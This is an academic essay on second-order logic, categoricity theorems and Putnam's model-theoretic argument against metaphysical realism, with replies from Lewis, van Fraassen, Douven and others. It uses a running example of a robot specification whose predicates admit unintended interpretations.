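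He also argues that the full semantics gives us no second way to find out what is true. Suppose no proof of a sentence φ is available, but someone claims that φ holds of the natural numbers because every full model of the axioms satisfies it. All those models are copies of the natural numbers, so the reason just restates the claim. Anything a mathematician or a proof-checking program derives from the axioms is also true in the deviant models, so derivations do not exclude those models as the full semantics does.

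### Where the meaning of "all" comes from

The definition of the full semantics uses the phrase "every subset", so it relies on a prior understanding of that phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) explicitly states the definition in set theory and takes the notion of a subset from there. But the standard set theory, ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), is a first-order theory, so the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem applies to it too, as Button and Walsh point out. If ZFC has any models, it has countable ones, and in a countable model "every subset of the natural numbers" covers only countably many sets.

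Putnam considers second-order logic near the end of *Models and Reality*, as one of several proposals for fixing what mathematical language is about. He replies that using the second-order formalism does not fix its intended interpretation, because the formalism admits Henkin models. Defenders of the proposal would have to credit the mind with special powers of "grasping second-order notions". Putnam regards this as a serious drawback, because he is addressing philosophers who want to explain understanding by how people use language, without any mysterious mental faculty.

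Button and Walsh find the same worry in Thomas Weston in 1976 and later in Charles Parsons, Hartry Field and Väänänen, among others. Dedekind's theorem was supposed to explain how we can have one particular structure in mind when we do arithmetic. To use it this way, we must first exclude the Henkin models that are not full. But the distinction between full models and the rest is itself abstract mathematics, so anyone who wonders how we grasp the natural numbers can also wonder how we grasp "every subset of an infinite domain".

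Meadows illustrates the difficulty by proving a version of the theorem in ACA₀, a modest first-order theory with one sort of variable for numbers and another for classes of numbers. The theorem says that any two well-founded models of Peano arithmetic are isomorphic, where "well-founded" means that any class containing some of the model's numbers contains a least one among them. But ACA₀ itself has nonstandard models, in which no class consists of exactly the standard numbers. In such a model, a number system containing nonstandard numbers can count as well-founded. Meadows asks why we should care that all number systems are isomorphic according to a theory whose own interpretation is in doubt. He is challenging the idea that the categoricity proof gives us a reason to believe arithmetic has a unique structure, and does not conclude that it lacks one.

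Väänänen is more conciliatory. He thinks second-order logic and set theory are in the same position, and that both have one intended structure or many deviant ones "depending on the perspective". We get categoricity if we speak informally and require models to be full, but not if we treat the theories as formal objects and consider every model that satisfies the rules of proof. On his view, the confusion comes from comparing informal second-order logic with formalised set theory and then attributing the difference to second-order logic itself.

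### Reasoning from the theorem in both directions

Nobody in this dispute rejects Dedekind's theorem. It supports the conditional claim that if "all subsets" has a definite meaning, then the axioms single out one structure for the natural numbers. Button and Walsh describe four attitudes a philosopher can take to this claim.

The simplest approach is to assume the full semantics from the start. If we already understand "all subsets", the categoricity theorem explains how a finite list of axioms can characterise an infinite structure. This approach is consistent, but it gives a sceptic no reason to accept the assumption.

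The philosopher Stewart Shapiro notes that mathematicians talk about *the* natural numbers, and argues that their practice makes little sense unless there is just one such structure. First-order axioms can't single it out, so he concludes that the best explanation is that mathematicians have more than first-order resources. Scientists often argue this way, and Shapiro can have evidence that the mind has these resources without explaining how it acquired them. But some logics weaker than full second-order logic also make arithmetic categorical, so the uniqueness of the natural numbers is not by itself evidence that we understand "all subsets" for every domain.

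Someone who denies that there is a single natural number structure can accept the categoricity theorem and conclude that, since arithmetic has many structures, "all subsets" must be indefinite too. Button and Walsh call this attitude algebraic, because it treats arithmetic the way everyone treats group theory, as a theory with many intended models.

Shapiro's more recent work, like Väänänen's, supports a holistic view that we come to understand second-order logic and mathematical structures together. Shapiro describes mathematics and logic as "a seamless whole". This removes the charge of circularity, since neither is meant to come first. But it also limits the theorem to showing that our ideas about sets and numbers fit together, and the theorem would show this even if both were indefinite in matching ways.

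### Boolos and the plural reading

Another defence tries to remove sets from the meaning of the quantifiers. W. V. Quine had called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing", arguing that its variables range over sets but its notation hides this. Boolos (1975), in *On Second-Order Logic*, replied that second-order validity is a natural extension of first-order validity. He found that, of the nineteen laws of validity in a standard textbook, only compactness fails for second-order logic. He also pointed out that second-order logic does not even imply that a set with two members exists, because that claim is false in a domain with one object.

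Boolos had to accept, however, that second-order logic couldn't be used to talk about all sets at once, because the objects in its domain must themselves form a set. The sentence ∃X∀x(X(x) ↔ x ∉ x) is valid, since it follows from comprehension. If x ranged over all sets and X over sets of them, the sentence would require a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Russell's paradox shows that there is no such set, because it would be a member of itself exactly if it were not.

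In the 1980s Boolos proposed reading the second-order quantifiers as plurals. "∃X" then means "there are some things such that", and "X(x)" means "x is one of them". The troublesome sentence now means that there are some sets such that any set is one of them exactly if it is not a member of itself. This is true, and it doesn't require those sets to form a further set.

English already has plurals of this kind. The 2007 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article quotes Boolos's example "There are some critics who admire only each other". David Kaplan proved that no first-order sentence is equivalent to it by replacing the critics with numbers and "x admires y" with "x is 0 or x is the successor of y". The sentence then means that there are some numbers, none of them 0, such that the predecessor of each is also one of them. This is false of the natural numbers, because counting down from any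 of them leads to 0. It is true in every nonstandard model of arithmetic, because the nonstandard numbers meet the condition. But the nonstandard models of true arithmetic agree with the natural numbers on all first-order sentences.

By denying the plural sentence, we can rule out nonstandard numbers without mentioning sets. This is a real gain against Quine's complaint. (The plural reading does not directly cover variables for relations, but in arithmetic single numbers can encode pairs, so sets of numbers can do the work of relations.)

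Boolos's plural reading does less against Putnam's objection. The rules for reasoning with plurals are the rules for one-place set variables in different words, and a Henkin model satisfies them. In such a model, "there are some numbers" covers only those pluralities that correspond to sets in the model's collection. If the nonstandard numbers do not form one of those sets, the denial of the plural sentence is true even though the model contains nonstandard numbers. Boolos's defenders can reply that we learn plurals from ordinary speech and do not understand "some things" as restricted in this way. That is plausible when we talk about some critics, but it is much less clear whether it extends to arbitrary infinite pluralities that nobody could list or describe.

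*What's So Bad about Second-Order Logic?* (Turner 2018) discusses a related view on which second-order quantifiers don't range over anything. "Fido is brown" commits us to Fido but not to brownness, so "Fido is some way or other" shouldn't commit us to such an entity either. Defenders of this view can treat models as mathematical devices for studying consequence that don't determine what the sentences mean. But Turner also connects the two kinds of semantics with two conceptions of properties. On an abundant conception, every set of objects corresponds to a property, as on the full semantics, while on a sparse conception some sets don't. "Some way or other" must be understood abundantly to exclude the intruders.

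### Zermelo's theorem and the continuum hypothesis

Almost everyone believes that there is only one natural number structure, so it is hard to tell how much of our confidence comes from Dedekind's theorem. Set theory is a better test because mathematicians disagree there.

Ernst Zermelo proved in 1930 that, given any two full models of second-order ZFC, either they are isomorphic or one is isomorphic to an initial segment of the other. Sets form a hierarchy of stages. The first stage is empty, and each later one contains all the sets whose members appeared earlier. Suppose we have matched the sets of two models up to some stage. Any collection of matched sets in one model then corresponds to a collection in the other. Because both models are full, each contains its collection as a set at the next stage, so the matching extends to that stage. This continues until one model runs out of stages.

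Full models can therefore differ in height, though never in which sets they contain at a given stage. For example, the sentence "some set is a full model of these axioms" is false in the shortest full model and true in any taller one, because the taller model contains the shortest one as a set.

The continuum hypothesis does not depend on a full model's height. The hypothesis, which goes back to Cantor, is that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the natural numbers or the real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that ZFC, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. The sets it concerns appear early. Väänänen places the real numbers, in one usual construction, seven stages after the first infinite stage, and every full model goes far beyond that. So the hypothesis is either true in all full models or false in all of them. Button and Walsh report that Georg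 Kreisel used this in 1967 to argue that the hypothesis has a definite truth value, even if nobody knows which.

Väänänen doubts that second-order logic contributes anything here. A set theorist who believes in a single universe of sets already holds that the continuum hypothesis is true or false in it, and the known axioms don't settle which in either framework. In fact, what counts as a logical truth in full second-order logic depends on the hypothesis, which ZFC leaves open. On the full semantics, one sentence in purely logical vocabulary is true only in domains the size of the real numbers, and another only in domains of the smallest uncountable size. The statement that these two sentences are equivalent is valid if and only if the hypothesis is true.

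Andrzej Mostowski, also writing in 1967, took Cohen's result to show that set theory resembles group theory. He remarked that nobody meant the axioms of set theory to have many different models, but they do, as those of group theory do. He considered second-order logic a part of set theory, so it could not provide an independent standard. Joel David Hamkins has more recently defended a similar view, on which there are many universes of sets, each with its own version of "all subsets".

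Cohen's method shows how this could work. For any finite part of ZFC, there are countable models M and M′, with M contained in M′, such that the continuum hypothesis is true in M and false in M′. M′ contains sets of natural numbers that M lacks. If that finite part includes the axioms that Zermelo's proof needs, his theorem is true in both models. It is then true in M that the hypothesis holds in all full models, and true in M′ that it fails in all of them.

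Kreisel's side can answer that M and M′ are countable and so omit nearly all the sets of natural numbers. If "all subsets" has the definite meaning it appears to have, neither model is the universe of sets, and their disagreement is insignificant. But Mostowski and Hamkins deny that the phrase has a definite meaning, and Zermelo's theorem can't settle this dispute because both sides accept it.

Mostowski himself acknowledged that if there are many set theories, none can have the central place in mathematics that set theory has had, and what they share may be too weak to serve as a foundation. Button and Walsh observe that one could use this to argue for Kreisel's side, since if set theory really is the foundation of mathematics, perhaps we do grasp the full semantics. Daniel Isaacson takes an intermediate position. He follows Kreisel on the continuum hypothesis but holds that whatever Zermelo's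 theorem leaves open, such as how far the stages go, is "genuinely undecided".

Arithmetic is much less exposed to this kind of doubt. M and M′ have the same natural numbers, so they agree on every arithmetical sentence, including every sentence of the form "this program halts". So one can doubt that the continuum hypothesis has a truth value and still be certain that a given program either halts or doesn't. The 2007 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article motivates the study of ω-models in much the same way, holding the natural numbers fixed because we think we understand them and leaving the range of the set variables open. But anyone who reasons this way has excluded the nonstandard numbers before using any second-order axiom, and so needs an explanation other than Dedekind's theorem of how that was possible.

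## The "just more theory" argument and Lewis's reply

If Dedekind's theorem can't explain how people have the standard numbers in mind, something else has to. Putnam thought the same difficulty arises for every other word. *Models and Reality* argues that if only the use of a language can connect it with the world, then "set", "electron" and even "cat" have no definite reference. The predicate "Person" in the robot's specification would have no definite reference either.

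### Putnam's premises

Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, uses three principles to describe the position under attack, which Putnam calls metaphysical realism. The first is that most objects in the world exist independently of minds, languages and theories. The second is that truth involves a correspondence between words and those objects. The third is that even an ideal theory, one that predicts every observation and is as simple and elegant as anybody could wish, might be radically false. For example, we might be brains in vats, or the world might have begun five minutes ago.

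A metaphysical realist has to explain what connects words with objects. Putnam mostly leaves aside the Platonists, who appeal to a special power of the mind to grasp abstract things, and aims at moderate realists, who want the correspondence without such a power. His argument has four premises:

1. To understand a language is to be able to use it.
2. Use constrains interpretation in only two ways. *Theoretical constraints* require that the sentences we accept, or would accept once inquiry was complete, come out true. *Operational constraints* require agreement with what we observe and measure.
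3. An interpretation that meets both sets of constraints counts as intended, since nothing else could disqualify it.
4. Any consistent theory that agrees with the observations has many such interpretations, and they differ over what its words refer to.

It follows that hardly any word has a definite reference. It also follows that an ideal theory can't be false, because it is true on every intended interpretation. Putnam does not believe that reference is so indefinite. He means the result to be absurd and to count against the realism that leads to it, though Button points out that readers often miss this.

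The fourth premise is the mathematical one. Putnam defends it separately for set theory, for physics and for everyday words.

### Measurements and the axiom V = L

Theoretical constraints alone don't exclude the unintended models of set theory that Skolem described. Putnam uses an axiom that Gödel put forward in 1938 to answer the suggestion that physical measurements could exclude some of them. The axiom, V = L, states that the universe of all sets, V, contains only the constructible sets, which make up L. A certain procedure builds these sets in stages along the ordinals, the numbers that continue counting into the infinite. Gödel briefly considered adopting the axiom as a stipulation about the meaning of "set", but he came to think it false, and many set theorists agree.

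Putnam asks what could make it false. He takes the true value of every physical magnitude that any being could measure, at every point of space and time with rational coordinates. Nobody will ever measure all these values, but there are only countably many of them. He then states a theorem that, for any countable set of real numbers, ZF (standard set theory without the axiom of choice) and V = L together have an ω-model (one with only the standard natural numbers) that contains every number in the set. The proof has four steps.

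1. One real number s can encode a countable set of them, so it is enough to show that every real number belongs to some ω-model of ZF and V = L. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, we need only consider countable models.
2. A real number can also encode a countable model. The claim therefore has the form "for every real number s there is a real number M such that …", where the remaining quantifiers range over natural numbers.
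3. The claim is true if we restrict it to constructible sets. L satisfies ZF and V = L and contains every constructible s. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem yields a countable model that contains s and agrees with L on every sentence, and by Gödel's results this model also belongs to L.
4. Joseph Shoenfield proved that any claim of this form is true of all sets if it is true of the constructible ones.

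Suppose that Gödel was right and that the physical record encodes a real number that is not constructible. By the theorem, some model contains that number and makes "every set is constructible" true. This is possible because the model's ordinals are abnormal. In a well-ordering, every non-empty part has a least member. Some orderings count as well-orderings in the model although they really have non-empty parts with no least member.

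If we formalise all of science in ZF and V = L, some model therefore gives every measurable magnitude its correct value. This model meets both sets of constraints, so by the third premise it is intended. Putnam infers that V = L has no truth value unless we settle on one, and he extends this to the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. He imagines extraterrestrials with a flourishing mathematics that rejects the axiom of choice, and thinks it would be wrong to say they had simply made a mistake.

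Timothy Bays pointed out in 2001 that the third step of the proof has a gap. L is too large to be a set, and the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, as ordinary set theory proves it, covers only structures that are sets. ZF alone cannot close the gap, because Putnam's theorem implies that ZF and V = L together have a model, and hence that ZF is consistent, which ZF cannot prove if it is consistent. A stronger axiom would close the gap, such as one that provides a stage high enough that the constructible sets below it satisfy all of ZF. But a set theorist who accepts that axiom will presumably count it among the theoretical constraints, and Putnam would then need a still stronger axiom to find a model of them. He mentions Jon Barwise's better theorem that every countable model of ZF has an extension satisfying V = L, but this too requires a countable model to begin with.

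A critic might also object that there are more than countably many facts to measure. We could have moved a detector that registers particles in a small region r centimetres to one side, for any real number r, and it would then have reported different facts. Putnam replies that we could know r only to a rational approximation, so the total is still countable. He adds that "would have reported" needs an interpretation like any other phrase. If we introduce a predicate for counterfactual connections, some model will interpret it so that the counterfactuals in our theory are true.

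The gap in the proof damages only the argument about set theory. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), regards the big theorems as inessential. For words outside set theory, Putnam needs only the mapping he had already used in *Realism and Reason*, which makes any consistent theory true of a world with enough things in it.

### From electrons to cats

For physics, Putnam keeps much more fixed. He assumes that observation words such as "red", "touches" and "push" are true of the right things and events among those that people can observe with their senses. An ideal theory that agrees with the observations is consistent, so by the completeness theorem it has a model. Putnam replaces the objects that stand for observable things in this model with the real things, and adjusts the predicates to match. In the new model, names of observable things refer to the right things and observation words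 are true of the right ones among them, but "electron" applies to whatever objects the model happens to supply.

This does not make the reference of "cat" indeterminate, since cats are observable. Putnam therefore weakens the operational constraint, requiring the ideal theory only to predict our sense data, the experiences we have when we look, listen and touch. The constraint then no longer fixes reference to observable things, so "cat" and "dog" can refer to different things in different models. Following Wittgenstein, he even argues that reference to past sense data is not fixed either, because attending to a present experience does not determine what it would be for another to resemble it.

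The argument relies heavily on this step, but a realist can reject it. Someone who holds that we perceive cats directly, without an inner layer of experiences in between, has no reason to treat sense data as the only fixed points. Putnam later used the argument explicitly against the idea of such a layer. Reynolds, in *The model theoretic argument, indirect realism, and the causal theory of reference*, defends this later version and suggests that those who explain reference by causes should accept direct perception.

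A simpler version uses the push-through construction. If we reinterpret "cat" to refer to dogs and "dog" to refer to cats, and reinterpret every other predicate to match, even sentences about observations keep their truth values.

### Every person breathes

The robot struck person a, and the specification is still true on the swapped reading, where "Person" stands for the crates c and d. An obvious remedy is to add a clause that is true of people and false of crates:

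5. Every person breathes.

In symbols, this is ∀x(Person(x) → Breathes(x)). Suppose "Breathes" stands for a and b, the two things in the room that breathe. The swapped reading fails because its "persons" are crates, which don't breathe. Since there must be exactly two persons and only two things breathe, "Person" can stand only for a and b. The robot has struck one of them, so the fourth clause is false as long as "Struck" also keeps its meaning.

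But if "Breathes" may be reread too, it can stand for c and d. All five clauses are then true, and the robot passes again. For any pair of "persons", four of the sixteen subsets of the room contain both, so each of the 24 models of the original clauses becomes four. How many remain depends on which predicates keep their intended meanings:

| Predicates that keep their intended meaning | Models over a, b, c and d | Those in which "Person" stands for a and b |
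|---|---|---|
| none | 96 | 16 |
| "Struck" | 12 | 0 |
| "Breathes" | 4 | 4 |
| "Struck" and "Breathes" | 0 | 0 |

The four models in the third row have the right persons, but "Struck" in each stands for something other than what the robot struck. The last row has no models, which is the correct result for a robot that has hit someone. The fifth clause is the same sentence in every row, but it excludes the swapped reading only where "Breathes" already has its meaning, and the clause can't give the word that meaning.

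In the physics version of the argument, "Breathes" and "Struck" would presumably count as observation words, and people and crates are observable, so the last row would apply and Putnam would not object to the remedy. The swapped reading survives only if Putnam may also reinterpret words for what we plainly see.

### Newman's objection to Russell

The mathematician Max Newman had made a similar point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell. Russell had suggested that we know only the structure of the unperceived physical world, meaning that we know the pattern of the relations among its parts but not which relations they are. Newman replied that this is hardly knowledge at all, because if there are enough things, we can always define relations among them that have the required pattern. The claim therefore tells us only something about how many things there are. Lewis credits Newman with anticipating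 Putnam's argument in everything but mathematical detail.

We can apply Newman's point to the robot by replacing all four predicates with variables. The five clauses then amount to the claim that there are sets X, Y, Z and W such that X and Y have exactly two members each and none in common, no member of X belongs to Z, and every member of X belongs to W. Logicians call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. It is true in any room with at least four objects, no matter what the robot does.

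If we keep "Struck" and "Breathes" and replace only "Person" and "Crate", the resulting Ramsey sentence is more demanding. It requires at least two breathing things that the robot has not struck, and two other things. This is false in the room, where b is the only breathing thing the robot has not struck. Everything the Ramsey sentence requires of the robot comes from the words we did not replace.

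*Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen 1997) explains that the same problem affected Lewis's earlier account of scientific terms. Lewis had proposed that when scientists introduce new words in a theory, the words refer to the only properties that fit the theory's description. But if any set of objects can count as a property, a consistent theory with an infinite model fits many different choices of properties, not just one. To save the proposal, Lewis had to exclude arbitrary sets from counting as properties.

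### Why a causal theory is "just more theory"

Many realists would say that causes connect words with things. Putnam himself, like Saul Kripke, had argued that speakers can refer to something through a historical chain of uses, without an accurate description of it. Gareth Evans and others went further and tried to use causal chains to explain how at least some basic words refer. On one such theory, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. "Person" would then refer to people, because people are the dominant source of our beliefs about persons.

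Putnam answers that if we add a causal theory of reference to our theory of the world, this "is just adding more theory". The added theory contains the word "causes", which also needs an interpretation. Suppose that a and b cause an airflow sensor e in the room to respond, and that someone adds the clause "a thing breathes if and only if it causes the sensor to respond". This clause is also true if "breathes" applies to the crates c and d instead and "causes" relates them to e, and the crates then count as "persons".

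Every model interprets "causes" in its own way, so if we define "refers" in terms of "causes", every model has its own version of reference too. Putnam writes that only "metaphysical glue" could attach "causes" to one definite relation. He accepts that psychology may well need a causal theory to describe how the senses take in information, but he objects that such a theory can't explain how the language it is stated in, including the word "causes", came to refer.

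### Conforming to a constraint

Lewis asks which account of reference would make this argument work. He begins with a detective who gives the name "Jack the Ripper" to whoever committed certain murders. The name refers to whoever fits that description, or comes closest. The words in the description already have meanings, so it may turn out that nobody fits.

*Global descriptivism* extends this method to the entire vocabulary at once. It says that our words refer to whatever would make our total theory true. No older words with meanings already fixed remain to constrain the choice of referents, and nearly any world contains suitable ones. So any consistent theory, ideal or not, comes out true unless the world contains too few things. Lewis finds this incredible, so he concludes that global descriptivism is false and that there must be some further constraint C on reference.

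Putnam would ask Lewis to state C, add the statement to total theory and reinterpret the whole. Lewis objects that this mistakes what C is. The requirement is that an interpretation conform to C itself, not that it make the statement of C true.

In the robot's room, let C be the requirement that "Breathes" apply to exactly those things that cause the sensor to respond. A reading that assigns the crates c and d to "Breathes", and pairs them with the sensor under "causes", makes the statement of C true, but it doesn't conform to C because crates do not cause the sensor to respond. C disqualifies the reading whether or not anybody writes C down. Writing C down adds another word to reinterpret, "causes", but requiring readings to conform to C moves us from the first row of the table to the third.

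Bays and several other critics say much the same, and many of them accuse Putnam of begging the question. Pérez Otero (2002) summarizes their complaint in *Reasoning about Non-Actual Possibilities*: realists hold that the facts a causal theory describes determine reference, and treating the theory as just more theory assumes that those facts do not obtain.

Model theory constrains the meaning of some words without adding sentences to the theory. The definition of truth in a model makes "not" express negation in every model, without any axioms about "not". Lewis endorses Robert Farrell's objection that Putnam has no right to exempt the logical words from reinterpretation. If "not" can have a definite meaning before the reinterpretation starts, Putnam needs to explain why "causes" can't.

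Lewis also wonders why Putnam doesn't use the same argument against Platonists, who say that the mind grasps sets directly. Putnam could reinterpret the word "grasps" as easily as "causes". If he thinks that supernatural grasping could fix reference without relying on a statement, then natural causes could do so too.

### A debate that the challenger always wins

Lewis admits that his reply may not convince. He imagines a challenger who asks how definite reference is possible, and a respondent who answers by describing a favourite constraint. The challenger points out that this answer is useless unless its words have definite reference, and asks how they got it. Repeating the same constraint would beg the question, and offering a different one would invite the same challenge. So the respondent can't win, but the original answer may still be correct, and its words may refer to the right things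 because of the constraint they describe. Lewis concludes that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another", and credits the diagnosis to Michael Devitt, who gave it for causal constraints.

There is also a better reason to think that every constraint is just more theory. We might suppose that a constraint holds because people have decided that their language should work that way. Language is a human convention, and Putnam insists that only we interpret our languages. The constraint would then depend on something we say or think, which is part of our total theory and so open to reinterpretation.

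Lewis thinks the real lesson of Putnam's argument is that this picture is wrong. On his view, what we say and think does not settle what our words refer to, or even how their reference is settled. Constraint C must hold without our having stipulated it. This is uncomfortable for anyone who writes specifications, because a definition is a stipulation. If Lewis is right, adding to the robot's specification is not enough to make "Person" refer to people, because reference also depends on constraints that nobody wrote.

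Lewis warns causal theorists not to replace their view with the claim that words refer to whatever fits a description in causal terms, since that description would be more theory. His own candidate for the constraint C is that some things are more natural than others and so more eligible as referents.

### Two relations between words and things

Lewis assumes that Putnam turned a constraint into a sentence and then reinterpreted the sentence. In a January 2026 draft, Shamik Dasgupta holds that Lewis misread the argument. He takes the difficulty to be that nothing marks one relation between words and the world as the correct one.

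The difficulty can be stated without reinterpreting any sentence. Suppose that C connects "Person" with a and b through some causal chain. Another relation, C*, connects "Person" with whatever we get by following the same chain and then swapping the people with the crates. C* is odd, but it exists just as C does. One interpretation conforms to C, and the swapped one conforms to C*. When Lewis says that an intended interpretation must conform to C, the critic grants that this is a definite requirement, different from making a sentence true, but asks why conformity to C is what counts, rather than conformity to C*.

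Lewis can reply that C is more natural than C*. That distinguishes them, but the critic can ask why reference should follow natural relations. Alternatively, Lewis can say that "refers" is our word for the relation that C determines, so it is unsurprising that "Person" refers to people and not crates. The critic will then ask what makes "refers" stand for that relation, which restarts the debate with the challenger.

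Lewis has shown that a causal constraint does not fail just because someone can reinterpret the sentence that states it. He says less about why C rather than C* constrains reference. Perhaps nothing explains this, just as nothing explains why "cat" refers to cats rather than to whatever "cat*" would refer to. If so, realists must either accept it as a basic fact or show that there is nothing to explain.

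### "Cat" denotes cats

Van Fraassen thinks there was nothing to explain. He traces the paradox to the step in which Putnam replaces "true" with "true on some interpretation". If anthropologists have only recordings of a remote tribe's language, Putnam's argument shows that they can't arrive at a unique translation. This result is unsurprising, and it is alarming only if we are in the same position with respect to our own language.

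Putnam tells his readers to pick a model and map its objects onto the pieces of the world. Van Fraassen replies that many such maps exist, but it doesn't follow that we can pick one. A perfect mathematical sphere has many possible coordinate systems, yet nobody can choose its north pole, because no point differs from the others. He argues that we can't specify any interpretation unless we can describe the pieces of the world. But if we can describe them, even just as cats or as water, we can also recognise that an interpretation is wrong when it does not assign cats to "cat".

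His example is a theory whose only non-logical word is "water". For every number n, the theory has an axiom stating that at least n things are water and another stating that at least n things are not. The theory is consistent and complete, but if the world contains only finitely many samples of water, it is false, even though some other interpretation of "water" would make it true.

Van Fraassen calls "'cat' denotes cats" a *pragmatic tautology*. The sentence could have been false, since "cat" might have come to mean rats, but no one who counts "cat" among her own words can coherently deny it. A Dutch speaker learning English can seriously ask, in Dutch, whether "cat" is a word for cats, but an English speaker who asks this in English has nothing to find out.

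Frisch (1999), in *Van Fraassen's Dissolution of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument*, thinks this reply fails as it stands but suggests what a successful one would look like. The reply also helps specification writers less than it helps other speakers. They can say in English that "Person" stands for people and reject the swapped reading on that ground. But the symbol belongs to a formal language, and a verifier that has only the clauses is in much the same position as the anthropologists with their recordings.

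### Douven's reconstruction

Most realists regard the "just more theory" move as a blunder. Douven (1999), in *Putnam's Model-Theoretic Argument Reconstructed*, offers a reading on which the move is legitimate and the argument valid. Let N be the claim that some natural relation, causal or otherwise, determines what words refer to. In simplified form, and following Pérez Otero's summary, the argument is this:

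1. N is an empirical theory, and realists hold that any empirical theory might be false.
2. Suppose, then, that N is false. Nothing now singles out one correspondence between words and things.
3. If truth is correspondence, and no correspondence is privileged, a theory is true as long as it is true on some interpretation.
4. N is consistent, so it is true on some interpretation.
5. Therefore N is true, which contradicts the supposition.

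Under the supposition that N is false, the facts a causal theory describes do not determine reference, so Putnam may treat the theory as more sentences to interpret. He need not assume that N is actually false, because he drops the supposition at the end. This also explains why Putnam exempts the Platonists. They do not regard their account of reference as an empirical theory, so the first step does not apply to them.

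Pérez Otero rejects the third step, arguing that a realist who came to believe that no correspondence was privileged would have no reason to keep equating truth with any kind of correspondence. This seems right. If nothing determined what the robot's four predicates stood for, we would say that the specification did not yet have a definite meaning, not that it was true because 96 readings make it true.

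Pérez Otero also finds a weakness in the first step. Scientists might have been wrong that water is H₂O, but on Kripke's view there is no possible situation in which water is anything else. So a theory can be open to doubt even if there is no possible situation in which it is false. He does not use this objection against N, because he thinks realists may have to admit that N could have been false. *Douven on Putnam's model-theoretic argument* (2003) likewise concludes that the reconstruction fails and that the realists' original objections stand.

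### Putnam's own way out

Putnam thinks the argument rests on a mistaken assumption. In his account, philosophers first explained the understanding of a language by its use. They then imagined the models as existing independently of any description, and asked which of them the language was about. But they had already described the entire use of the language and still had no interpretation, so nothing was left that could supply one. Putnam concludes that "[e]ither the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can."

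He chooses the first alternative and changes the account of understanding to make it work. On his account, to understand a sentence is to know how to verify it, not to know the conditions under which it corresponds to the world. His example is intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics on which we understand a statement if we can recognise a proof of it. For an intuitionist, to say that an object exists is to say that we can carry out a certain construction, so the object comes with a description from the start and nothing more is needed to connect the two.

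Unlike the intuitionists, Putnam wants to keep classical mathematics, and he admits that their notion of proof does not carry over to empirical science. Empirical evidence comes in degrees, later findings can overturn it, and it usually bears on whole theories rather than single sentences. He therefore speaks of an evolving network of verification procedures that speakers may possess only collectively.

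On this view, Putnam can say that a model which exchanges cats with dogs is unintended because we do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. We recognise the model as unintended from the description that introduces it. Putnam argues that a metaphysical realist can't give this answer, because they would first have to explain how the words of that description refer. Van Fraassen makes a similar point when he remarks that "cat" denotes cats, but he reaches it by considering what speakers can coherently deny, without relying on Putnam's theory of understanding.

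Putnam's position makes truth partly dependent on verification. He accepts that some facts are "soft", in that they depend partly on our interests and decisions, and he suggests that V = L may be one of them. Lewis thinks the argument gives no reason to go that far. Even if it succeeded, there would still be a world with its own objects and relations. For example, the robot would still have struck a, regardless of what "Struck" and "Person" stand for. Our words would have too many intended interpretations, but that casts no doubt on the existence of the things they might refer to.

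Button's view falls between these positions. He thinks the model-theoretic arguments should weaken confidence in the realism Putnam attacked, but he finds no replacement that deserves to be fully accepted.

Skolem had drawn a similar conclusion about mathematics alone. Putnam quotes him as saying that most mathematicians want their subject to deal, in the end, with computations that someone can perform. This is appealing for numbers, since people learn what "plus" means by adding. We have no such procedure for "person". We recognise people by sight, voice and sometimes sensor, and with any of these methods we can mistake a crate for a person.

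## Weaker logics and the appeal to computation

To exclude nonstandard numbers, induction only has to apply to the set of standard numbers. Full semantics provides this set along with every other subset of the domain, which is far more than arithmetic needs. Several weaker logics also exclude nonstandard numbers, but a sceptic can ask how we understand their new vocabulary too. Some philosophers therefore appeal to computation, since people could add long before anyone had axioms for addition.

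### Five additions to first-order logic

Button and Walsh discuss three additions to first-order logic that each exclude every nonstandard number when combined with the usual axioms of arithmetic: the quantifier "finitely many", infinitely long disjunctions, and the Härtig quantifier "equally many".

| Addition | Axiom or rule | What we must already understand |
|---|---|---|
| "there are finitely many" | for every x, there are finitely many y < x | "finite" |
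| transitive closure | every x except 0 is reachable from 0 by steps of S | a chain of finitely many steps |
| omega-rule | from φ(0), φ(S(0)), φ(S(S(0))), … infer ∀x φ(x) | "one premise for every numeral" |
| infinitely long disjunctions | for every x, x = 0 or x = S(0) or x = S(S(0)) or … | the final "…" |
| "equally many" | if there are equally many numbers below x and below y, then x = y | sameness of size, even for infinite collections |

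The axiom that every number has finitely many predecessors rules out nonstandard models because a nonstandard number is greater than every standard number, and so has infinitely many predecessors. But suppose we read "there are finitely many φ" as "some number is greater than every φ". For the ordinary natural numbers the two readings agree, since a set of them is finite exactly when it has an upper bound. On the deviant reading, the axiom is true in every model of Peano arithmetic, because each number is greater than all its predecessors. Every sentence with the new quantifier that is true of the natural numbers is also true, on this reading, in the nonstandard models of true arithmetic. So the quantifier helps only if "finitely many" already has its ordinary meaning. Button and Walsh quote Stephen Read's complaint that such a quantifier merely "shifts the problem" from the axioms to the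 semantics of the logic.

The transitive closure of a relation R relates x to y if a finite chain of R-steps leads from x to y. Engineers need this notion to state that a program can never get from its starting state to an unsafe one. Dedekind refused to define the numbers by finite chains because he thought the definition would be circular. A logic of transitive closure treats finite chains as part of the logic instead of defining them.

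The omega-rule lets us infer ∀xφ(x) from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(S(0)), φ(S(S(0))) and so on. If we add it to Peano arithmetic, we can derive every true arithmetical sentence, because a universal sentence follows once we have derived all its instances. The resulting theory, true arithmetic, still has nonstandard models. To exclude them, we must require the rule to preserve truth even when φ contains a name for an arbitrary object in the model. Let c name a nonstandard number. Then 0 ≠ c, S(0) ≠ c, S(S(0)) ≠ c and so on are all true, but ∀x(x ≠ c) is false, so the model violates the requirement. However, no verifier can apply the rule by checking its premises one by one, because there are infinitely many of them.

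Nobody can write out an infinitely long disjunction either. We could describe one with a program that prints the disjuncts one by one, but then the disjunction consists of whatever the program prints after finitely many steps.

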